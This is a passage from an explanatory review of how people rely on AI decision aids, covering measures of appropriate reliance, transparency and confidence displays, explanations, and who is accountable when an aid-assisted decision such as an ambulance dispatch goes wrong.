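reliance loss = (180 − 178) / 20 = 0.10

discrimination loss = (178 − 158) / 20 = 1.00

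The losses add up to more than 1 because the dispatcher fell below the baseline. Almost all of the loss comes from choosing the wrong calls on which to follow the aid. When the two disagreed, the dispatcher accepted 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and so barely distinguished between them. Urging this dispatcher to trust the aid more or less would help very little.

For the other two dispatchers who scored 158, the framework gives quite different diagnoses:

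| | First dispatcher | Follows nearly always | Follows seldom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Holds out against wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Calls right | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| Follows aid in disagreements | 42 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Calls lost to the wrong rate | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Calls lost to poor discrimination | 20 | 4 | 0 |

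The benchmark of 180 is an upper bound, because real operators may have no way of knowing whether they or the aid is right. Suppose the only clue is whether the telephone line is bad, and that bad lines account for 12 of the 20 calls where only the dispatcher was right but only 4 of the 40 where only the aid was right. The best policy is then for dispatchers to trust the aid on clear lines and themselves on bad ones, which gets 120 + 36 + 12 = 168 calls right. This policy follows the aid in 44 disagreements, so by this standard a dispatcher who followed it in 42 relied on it slightly too little. With no clue, the best policy would be to follow the aid every time.

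For real experiments, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. The framework can also weight errors differently, so that a missed cardiac arrest counts for more than an unnecessary ambulance.

They applied it to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the aid too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so no explanation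 could have made the combination much better than the aid alone.

### What 106 experiments found

The pattern in the example, where the pair does better than the person but worse than the aid, is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make results from different tasks comparable, it used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. The combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than the human alone, with *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), although there were signs that publication bias may have inflated that figure. In tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as most operators' decisions do,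 the combination also did worse than the better of the two, with *g* = −0.27.

When the AI was more accurate than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). When the people were more accurate, the combination beat both (0.46). In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, people scored 55% at detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, skilled operators should do better than the average result implies, but the meta-analysis did not test that explanation.

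The average may also not apply to trained operators because the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks may not resemble the way organisations use AI outside the laboratory. The results varied widely, and an estimated 97.7% of the variation reflected something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular aid. The comparison with the AI alone matters less to a deployer that cannot lawfully or safely let the software decide. Such a deployer mostly needs to know whether its staff do better with the aid than without it.

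Most participants also lacked the time that operators have to get used to an aid. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 cases, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions the combination did somewhat better relative to the stronger partner, by 0.34 on the same scale, but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

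Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can do together. This conclusion is less convincing for dispatchers, because they get little more feedback than most of the participants did.

### The missing first judgement

Both the conditional measures and the framework of Guo and colleagues require the operator's judgement from before the advice appeared. Experimenters can ask for it, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. (Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22.) Ordinary work seldom leaves such a record, although a study in Nigerian clinics did collect judgements before and after the advice. On an emergency call, the alert appears while the dispatcher is still deciding, and the log stores only the alert and the eventual decision. An analyst who had the log from the example and knew every outcome could count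 10 rejections of right advice and 8 of wrong advice, but could not tell from the log that the dispatcher had initially disagreed with right advice 40 times and with wrong advice 20 times.

A deployer could make operators enter their own judgement before seeing the system's advice. But there is no time for this in a suspected cardiac arrest, and it changes the behaviour under study. People who have already committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may partly explain why their participants changed their answers so rarely. They suggest instead using a model to predict the first judgement, built from cases that people handled without advice, though this introduces its own errors.

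Another option is to run the aid on every case but hide its advice on a random half. In a hypothetical trial with two comparable sets of 200 calls and the numbers used above, the aid is right on 160 calls in each set. Dispatchers decide correctly on 120 of these without its advice and 150 with it, so the advice corrects 30 of 40 mistakes, or 75%. On the 40 calls where the aid is wrong, dispatchers decide correctly on 20 without the advice and 8 with it, so they keep 8 of 20 correct judgements, or 40%.

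This method gives both conditional measures without asking anyone for a first judgement. However, it gives them only for the group as a whole, and it assumes that advice never changes a decision it agrees with. It also requires many cases with reliable outcomes and a deployer willing to withhold advice that might have helped.

### Agreement counted as trust

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users agree with an AI and follow it. The chatbot built for *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) is a recent example. It continuously estimates how much its user trusts it, giving a weight of 0.845 to whether the user accepts or rejects its output and 0.155 to the user's own ratings. By this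 measure, dispatchers who obey alerts only to avoid a supervisor's review would appear highly trusting.

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) explicitly use reliance as a stand-in for trust because no definitive measure of a person's inner trust exists. They define miscalibration as the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions. By that definition, the three dispatchers in the table are equally miscalibrated because each gets 158 calls right, even though one almost always follows the aid and another seldom does.

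The conditional measures avoid the crudest version of this mistake because they don't count agreement that would have happened anyway. They still measure only reliance, so a researcher who wants to know about trust also has to ask the operators.

Benk and Sokol also argue that all such measures assume a fixed question with a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who follows an aid's correct advice about which path is shorter, is caught there in a storm without shelter, and is injured. The aid deserved the hiker's trust about distance, but shelter mattered more. In their view, the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once someone has settled what the decision is about.

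Appropriate reliance is harder to measure for some aids than for others. There is a definite answer to whether a caller was reporting a cardiac arrest, but whether a caller belonged on the nurse line depends partly on how much risk the service accepts. Until the service has decided that, nobody can say whether a dispatcher who overrode the recommendation relied on the aid too little.

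## What the aid should show the operator

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school experiment and found that most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the aid's answers to accept. A better display might help, but only if something on it looks different when the aid is wrong. A display that is equally persuasive whether the aid is right or wrong can change how often operators follow the advice without improving their choice of when to follow it.

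### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a scheme for the US Army that many later designers have used. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The scheme divides information about an aid into three corresponding levels. Level 1 covers what the aid is doing, including its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal. Level 3 covers what the aid predicts will follow and how uncertain that prediction is.

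Here is how an invented recommendation to an ambulance dispatcher might look:

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. What | Send ambulance 14. It is free and 6 km from the caller. |
| 2. Why | Ambulance 9 is only 4 km away, but its route crosses a bridge listed as closed. |
| 3. What next | Ambulance 14 should arrive in 9 minutes (7 to 13 minutes on nine out of ten similar trips). Ambulance 9 would take 12. |

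If the dispatcher knows that the bridge reopened this morning, level 2 exposes the mistake. Level 3 without level 2 makes the bad advice look better, because 9 minutes is faster than 12. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. That saves reading time, but here it removes level 2, the only line the dispatcher could have corrected.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. They expect the extra reading to add to the operator's workload, although an aid can offset some of this by calculating figures for the operator, such as the travel times above.

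*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes several tests of the model. In one, students reviewed software-generated plans for unmanned vehicles. They were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. In a replication with a slightly different display, students again performed best with the most information, but they responded more slowly.

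Another pair of experiments suggests that this benefit is easily lost. Participants guided a convoy while software recommended changes of route. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw both the reason and the age of the report ("1 hour"). The reason made participants less complacent and improved their choices. When the age was added, the results were about the same as with no reason, probably because participants could not tell what an hour-old fog report meant for current conditions. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped much, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

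The broadest evidence comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, who reviewed 17 experiments. They grouped them by what the participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the aid's proposals | 6 | Generally better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, with no added workload; response times mixed |
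| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear |

The first row is closest to decision support, and its findings are encouraging for designers. But 12 of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts, and only two clearly used professional operators, one with airline pilots and the other with licensed nuclear control room staff. In the nuclear study, operators did better when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it concerned. When the researchers tested automation that ran the whole plant and showed its activities on separate displays, the benefit disappeared and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the type of automation had also changed.

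Later work has involved more professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and performance but not mental workload.

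### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the aid's estimate of how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. The score is calibrated if, among all the recommendations that carry a score of 80%, about 80% turn out to be right. The invented aid below fails that test:

| Score shown | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
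| 60% | 300 | 150 | 50% |

An aid's average confidence score may be 80% when it is right in only 700 of 1,000 cases. The developer can fix this by relabelling the scores, for example by showing 85% where the screen used to show 95%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made this kind of correction in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* because their language model's raw scores were poorly calibrated. They used isotonic regression, which estimates from separate cases how often the model is right at each score and never assigns a lower success rate to a higher score.

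Confidence scores can help a person with limited time decide which of a model's answers to check. Bansal and colleagues split 50 reviews into two halves by the model's confidence. The model got one wrong among the 25 on which it was most confident and seven among the other 25.

However, calibration alone does not guarantee that a confidence score is useful. If the aid in the table showed 70% for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use the score to decide which advice to doubt. A score can also be right on average but wrong for identifiable groups. The nurse who assumed 70% for every patient, for example, was wrong about both adults and children.

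The bigger danger is that conditions change. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) built a face-matching aid for airport security that was 95% accurate on its test data but about 56% accurate on a set of difficult photographs. The aid computed its confidence from how far a pair of photographs lay from a cut-off fixed during development, so a score of 90% does not guarantee nine correct answers in ten on new faces.

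An aid can show a second score for how familiar the case is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin cancer aid that showed a melanoma score and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the model's training data. In one kind of case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11. The low reliability score is a valuable warning, but the user still has to decide how much to trust a near-certain diagnosis of an unfamiliar image.

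### Explanations of a single output

An explanation usually points to the parts of the input that influenced the output most, such as words in a transcript or regions of an image. This is meant to help operators notice when the reasons make no sense.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 online participants, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the admission questions. Each condition had about 100 people per task.

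People helped by the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw the words that influenced its answer. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was correct, which improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

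When one of the researchers tried to improve the explanations by selecting the highlighted phrases by hand, accuracy on the reviews did not rise significantly. Another version explained two competing answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the doubtful answers less often but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because someone can have good reason to doubt the aid and still not know the right answer.

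Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the AI after seeing obvious errors. They could learn this because the experiment told them after every review whether they had been right, which emergency dispatchers seldom find out.

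Explanations did improve results in earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues examined, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so simply accepting more of its answers would have helped. For example, in a study on predicting low blood oxygen, doctors alone scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.81, and the two together scored 0.78.

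An explanation probably helps when the operator can check it against something else. A dispatcher who sees "not breathing" highlighted in the transcript, but heard the caller say "now breathing", has caught a serious mistake. If the transcript is correct but the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, the same highlighting only makes the conclusion look well founded. The closed bridge in the ambulance example is a good explanation because the dispatcher may know that the bridge is open.

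### Known limits and track records

A developer often knows in advance where an aid fails and can warn operators, but Ventura and colleagues found that such warnings had little effect on the public. They showed 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to the skin cancer aid, ranging from no examples to a demonstration that slight blurring, rotation or a change in brightness could greatly alter the prediction. Each participant then saw 15 of the aid's predictions and rated how much they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was.

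People who saw the demonstration differed from those with the least information on some ratings of individual cases, but the results were inconsistent. On a general trust questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's prior attitudes. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained on average about 31% of the variance in how far trust ratings differed from the aid's measured performance, and the introduction added only 3%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between rating and performance would vary with the aid's performance on each set even if everyone gave every set the same rating. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variance and the introduction a further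 5.4%. The participants made no diagnoses, so the study measured their opinions of the aid, not their reliance on it.

A general warning only works if the operator remembers it and recognises the situation when it arises. An operator can easily forget "Less accurate on poor telephone lines" after dozens of calls. If the software can detect a poor line, it could show the warning on the screen at that moment, when it would be harder to miss. Many limits are unknown until the aid fails, so no warning can cover them.

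Track records show how often the aid has been right before. They suit an operator who gets little feedback, but only if somebody collects the outcomes, and a record based on few cases is imprecise. If eight of the last ten alerts for children were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). With 160 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. But by the time there are that many cases, the developer may have updated the model, so the record would describe a different aid. A record from elsewhere is also risky to rely on, as the face-matching figures show. The 2026 trial of coloured warnings for physicians also displayed the model's benchmark accuracy, but never on its own.

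The accuracy operators observe may influence their trust in an aid and their reliance on it more than any official figure they read, as often happened in earlier experiments that Ventura and colleagues cite.

### Making the operator judge first

These methods all add information beside the advice. Another approach withholds the advice until the operator has recorded an opinion. Buçinca and colleagues studied such designs in 2021, calling them cognitive forcing functions because they make the user think about the case before seeing an answer. Ventura and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that requiring an independent judgement first reduces over-reliance and can improve the joint result of user and aid, even when the aid also offers explanations.

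Operators who judge a case before seeing the aid's advice can compare the two and re-examine the case if they disagree. Their first judgement also gives researchers the record they need to measure appropriate reliance. In Salehi and colleagues' face-matching aid, security officers had to compare two photographs before the AI's answer appeared. The group's earlier work had found that judging first increased accuracy. Officers judged first in both versions of this aid, however, so the experiment comparing them cannot show how much that step contributed.

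The design makes no sense for an alert meant to point out something the operator has missed, and it adds time to every case in order to catch errors in a few. Busy staff may also start entering whatever gets them to the next screen. Because people can be slow to abandon a first answer, a deployer should check that a fall in wrong acceptances of the aid's advice has not brought a rise in wrong rejections.

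### A simulation that credits transparency with 73%

In contrast to these mixed results, *When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reports that transparency explained 73% of the variance in trust calibration, more than the AI's reliability did. The study used no human participants. It was a computer simulation in which 24,000 artificial drivers each made 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. The assistant was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time and offered one of four levels of transparency, ranging from no information to confidence, reasons and uncertainty together.

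The figure itself is a partial eta squared, which statisticians define as

(variation due to transparency) / (variation due to transparency + unexplained variation)

The denominator leaves out the variation due to reliability, so the result is not a share of the total. The published values are 0.733 for transparency, 0.272 for reliability and 0.048 for their interaction, which add up to more than 1. Calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal groups, the shares of all the variation are about 66% for transparency, 9% for reliability and 1% for the interaction. The other 24% comes from differences between the artificial drivers.

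Even 66% would be a striking result in people, but here it follows from how the researchers programmed the simulated drivers. On average, the drivers lowered their trust three times as fast after an error as they raised it after a success. Under the simplest such rule, trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, by the same arithmetic as in Guo and Yang's model. In the simulation, trust reached 0.86 with full transparency. Without transparency, average trust stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 even after 1,000 decisions. The program must therefore have made learning depend on transparency. Real people can learn from results without an explanation, as most participants in Guo and Yang's drone experiment did.

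Better calibration also did little to improve the simulated decisions. Accuracy rose from 69.2% without transparency to 72.1% with full transparency, compared with 71.3% for unaided drivers. A driver who always followed the assistant would have been right 73.3% of the time, averaged over the three levels of reliability. The simulation may be useful for generating hypotheses, but a deployer should not cite the 73% as evidence that showing staff more information will calibrate their trust.

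### When there is no time to weigh advice

Most of these devices rely on the operator having time to judge the aid. The pilots interviewed for *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) said they would not have that time in an emergency. The researchers described a flight that must divert because a passenger has a heart attack, and they demonstrated two mock-ups of an aid. One was a table of nearby airports with details such as flight time, weather and distance to a hospital. The software marked values that needed attention but did not recommend an airport. In the other, the pilot chose and ordered the criteria and the software ranked the airports.

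The pilots wanted an aid they could rely on. Asked about the risk that it might lack information, one replied that if he had to allow for that, "I wouldn't use it at all", because doing so would take more of his attention than making the decision himself. The pilots seemed to prefer the table with hints. One recalled only four or five diversions in twelve years, so an aid reserved for diversions would be unfamiliar when he needed it. Throughout a flight, pilots already check which airports they could land at, and a tool that helps with this every day would let them discover its weaknesses while nothing is at stake.

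They also cared more about where the information came from than about how the software processed it. One suggested links back to the original data in the flight briefing, which a pilot can also check.

Storath and colleagues interviewed only three pilots, and they describe their findings as preliminary and not empirically validated. Their preferred design also does not remove the problem of trust. No developer can guarantee that the data are complete, and when the researchers raised the example of a no-fly zone missing from the system, one pilot answered that the system would have to recognise such things. A table with hints also gives no sign when it misses a problem, since a value without a warning looks safe. But it lets operators do much of the work of learning when to trust the aid during a calmer time.

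This approach suits some dispatch decisions better than others. Throughout the shift, a screen could show which districts are short of ambulances, so the dispatcher would already know this when a call arrived. It could not prepare the dispatcher in the same way to recognise a cardiac arrest, because the emergency begins with the call.

### How much to disclose

The argument for showing more is that operators can only correct what they can see. They often know things the software does not, like the reopened bridge, and seeing the aid's reasons helps them recognize where that knowledge applies. The experiments in which people responded to an aid's proposals mostly support this view.

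One reason to show less is to save time. In the experiment by Salehi and colleagues, officers with the more informative face-matching display took 13.3 seconds per decision instead of 11.3. Their accuracy was 77% instead of 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An extra two seconds per traveller adds up in a queue. Extra detail can also confuse operators, as the age of the fog report did, or persuade them to accept bad advice, as the explanations did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

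Showing the operator more detail makes sense when they have time to read it and independent knowledge to check it against, particularly if the aid's errors follow a pattern that an expert would recognise. Planning a shift or investigating a security warning often meets those conditions. When a decision is due in seconds, a clear recommendation with a well-tested confidence score may be better, and the explanation can wait for the review afterwards. A deployer can combine the two by keeping the main display short and putting the rest behind a button, but it must assume that busy staff will not press it, so anything they need to catch a dangerous error belongs on the main display.

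### Documents for those who buy or approve an aid

A hospital or airport deciding whether to adopt the aid needs much of the information that an operator has no time to read. The buyer has weeks to decide and wants to know which data the developer used, where the aid has been tested and for which people it works poorly. Besides meeting any legal duty to inform users, developers can give buyers this information in standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limits.

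The Multisource AI Scorecard Table is a checklist for designing and evaluating such aids, and one of the few that researchers have tested with practitioners. A team supported by the US intelligence and homeland security authorities adapted it from standards for human intelligence reports. Its nine criteria are sourcing, uncertainty, the distinction between data and conclusions, alternatives, relevance to the user, logic, change over time, accuracy and visual presentation. Each receives a score from 1 to 4, so totals range from 9 to 36.

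Salehi and colleagues built two versions of each of two aids, one designed to score high on the table and the other low. They tested the face-matching aid with 146 airport security officers and the document-summarising aid with 23 intelligence analysts.

| | High-scoring design | Low-scoring design |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching: scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Face matching: trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 |
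| Face matching: accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Document summaries: scorecard total | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Document summaries: trust rating | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Document summaries: quality of report (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 |

The scorecard distinguished the designs as intended, and people who gave an aid a higher score tended to trust it more. Performance did not differ significantly for either aid, and the analysts' reports were, if anything, slightly worse with the high-scoring version. Salehi and colleagues accept that the link between the scorecard and appropriate trust is still unresolved.

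The officers rated the high-scoring face matcher significantly more accurate than the other version (2.82 against 2.42), although both used the same algorithm. More information had made the same model seem more accurate. This should worry a buyer, because officers who had used the aid for about half an hour could judge whether its screen was informative but could not check its training data or its error rate on other faces.

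A buyer should therefore treat the scorecard as a list of questions for the developer, and test the aid's accuracy on the buyer's own cases. The answers then have to reach operators in a form they can use while working, because a note deep in a technical file will not help a dispatcher during a call. If the documents show that the developer never tested a dispatch aid on calls about children, the ambulance service can switch it off for those calls or put a warning on the screen when the caller mentions a child.

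## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the ambulance service reads that the developer never tested its aid on calls about children, but leaves it on for those calls anyway. A dispatcher is reassured when the aid gives no alert, and misses a child's cardiac arrest. The dispatcher made the decision, but the service chose where to use the aid and the developer chose what to test. Who has to explain themselves afterwards, and to whom, depends largely on what these organisations arranged, or failed to arrange, before the call.

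### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, as Bovens notes elsewhere, and so can the forum. For a dispatch aid the relationships might look like this:

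| Actor | Forum | What the actor has to explain | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Supervisor or professional board | Why they dismissed or followed an alert | Retraining, loss of licence |
| Ambulance service (deployer) | Regulator, court or elected council | Why it used the aid for these calls and how it prepared staff | Fine, damages, order to stop |
| Developer | The service as its customer, regulator, court | How it tested the aid and which limits it disclosed | Lost contract, recall, damages |
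| Regulator | Parliament, auditors, court | Why it allowed the aid or failed to act | Public criticism, reversed decision |

The software has no row because it cannot justify its conduct or suffer a penalty. Different forums may reach different verdicts on the same call. For example, a professional board could clear the dispatcher while a court orders the service to pay damages.

A forum also has to know that there is something to ask about, as the late questions from Seattle's city council illustrate.

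People also call an organisation accountable as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. Any deployer can claim the virtue in a policy document, but checking for the mechanism means asking who can already question the deployer and what would happen if the answers were poor.

### Before the aid goes into use

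According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on accountability, actors are mostly held to account after the event, though they often anticipate it. Much of what an investigator will later want to know about a decision aid depends on preparation, so the deployer has to decide in advance who may dismiss an alert, who may switch off the whole aid, and what training each of them needs.

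Authority and competence can easily end up with different people. A shift manager may be authorised to switch off the software but not know how to tell when it is failing, while a technician who sees the fault may not have the authority to act.

Time matters as much as either. If a security warning takes half an hour to investigate, an analyst can properly examine 16 in an eight-hour shift. A deployer that sends the same analyst 100 warnings in a shift makes them responsible for at least 84 decisions they have no time to make carefully. If the deployer doesn't decide which warnings may go unexamined, the analyst will have to decide and take the blame for it.

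### What an investigator can learn from a log

A useful record contains what the aid showed, when it showed it, which version produced it, and how the operator responded. Here is an invented log of one overridden alert:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Call opened. Model version 3.2 running, alert threshold 0.60 |
| 14:02:58 | Score reaches 0.64. Alert appears on the screen of dispatcher 27 |
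| 14:03:20 | Dispatcher 27 selects "dismiss", with the reason "breathing normally" |
| 14:03:45 | Dispatcher 27 sends an ambulance without lights and sirens |
| 14:17:05 | Crew arrives and reports a cardiac arrest |

An investigator can tell from this that the aid was working, which the Copenhagen dispatchers could not know during a call. The alert appeared 48 seconds into the call, and the dispatcher dismissed it 22 seconds later. Someone other than the dispatcher chose the threshold of 0.60, and at 0.65 this score would not have triggered an alert. With the version number, the developer can run the recorded call through the same model and check whether it gives the same score, provided the developer still has version 3.2 and the service still has the recording.

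The log does not show whether the patient was breathing normally at 14:03. The caller may have correctly reported normal breathing, and the patient's heart may have stopped ten minutes later. Or the caller may have described occasional gasps, which the dispatcher misunderstood. The investigator needs the audio to tell which happened. The audio would not settle whether the dispatcher selected "breathing normally" just because it was the first item on the menu and the quickest way to clear the screen. The log also lacks the dispatcher's opinion before the alert, for the same reason that reliance is hard to measure in ordinary work.

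One log entry is not enough to judge whether the dispatcher handles alerts badly. In Copenhagen, about 18% of alerts were correct. At that rate, a dispatcher who dismissed 50 alerts at random would wrongly dismiss about nine. If dispatcher 27 dismissed 50 over the year and three turned out to be cardiac arrests, including this call, the dispatcher had probably been choosing quite well. An investigator who starts from the death and looks only at this entry will see only that the dispatcher dismissed a correct warning.

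The record also lacks context that may explain the click. The dispatcher may have been handling two calls, or a manager may have complained about too many ambulances going out with sirens. The service is responsible for those choices and has to record them separately, along with who approved the threshold and each new version, so that the dispatcher's conduct isn't the only conduct documented in detail.

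### Overriding, stopping and putting things right

According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, no model can allow for every condition, so its suggestions will sometimes be wrong or misleading. This is the basic reason for letting people override an aid. An override deals with only one case, so someone also needs the power to stop the aid altogether, for example after three dispatchers report within an hour that it is transcribing callers incorrectly. If only the developer's support desk can do that, and it closes at five, the service has no practical way to stop the aid at night.

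Stopping an aid that only advises should be simple, because the dispatcher can still take calls. It becomes harder if the service has cut staff because it expected the aid to save time, or if newer dispatchers have never worked without it.

When a decision causes harm, an investigation should be able to reach whoever can correct the cause. Retraining the dispatcher won't fix a badly chosen threshold, for example. To get redress, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation, the patient or family also needs to know that a decision aid was involved, which callers in Seattle did not know.

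### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She found that people repeatedly attributed the failure to a human who had only limited control over the system. Her term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, adds the safety driver in an Uber test car.

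Whether Dispatcher 27 becomes a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had. A dispatcher who ignored a clear description of gasping despite having a working aid, enough time and good training would deserve some of the criticism. The case would be quite different if the software had skipped the call because its servers were overloaded and the screen had not shown this. The term refers to misplaced blame, so it does not excuse every operator whom an inquiry criticises.

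Green (2022) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, arguing that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argues that the rules then make a flawed tool look acceptable, because a person has the final say, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the tool does. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he points out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

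Green's argument is awkward for decision aids, because a person always has the final say and a vendor can answer almost any complaint about accuracy by pointing to the operator. The evidence on reliance partly supports Green, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when the advice they received contained planted errors. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were more accurate than the AI did better with it than either did alone. Skilled staff with time and information of their own may be good overseers, and a deployer ought to find out whether its staff are.

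That is the best reply to Green, and he accepts much of it. He proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. His proposal still allows human oversight, but it moves the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to rely on it.

The proof is harder than it sounds. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective, or for when an overseer has recognised automation bias. A plausible figure can mislead. Take 1,000 recommendations of which 100 are wrong, and staff who catch half of the errors but also reject 10% of the right recommendations:

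errors that get through = 100 − 50 = 50

right recommendations rejected = 10% of 900 = 90

total errors with oversight = 50 + 90 = 140

Suppose an AI aid makes 100 mistakes, and the staff overseeing it catch 50 of them but add more than 50 of their own. The deployer could truthfully report that its staff catch half of the aid's mistakes, even though oversight has increased the total. The oversight may still be worthwhile if the errors staff catch are much more serious than the ones they add. A deployer therefore has to report how many errors staff catch, how many they add, and how much each kind matters. It can estimate these numbers by planting known errors in training exercises, although staff who expect a test may check more carefully than usual.

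### Does having to answer for a decision change it?

Accountability might also make operators use an aid better. Most of the early evidence comes from one group of American researchers who used a simulated flight task. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students who had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half used an automated monitor, which failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

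Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without it because the monitor was usually right.

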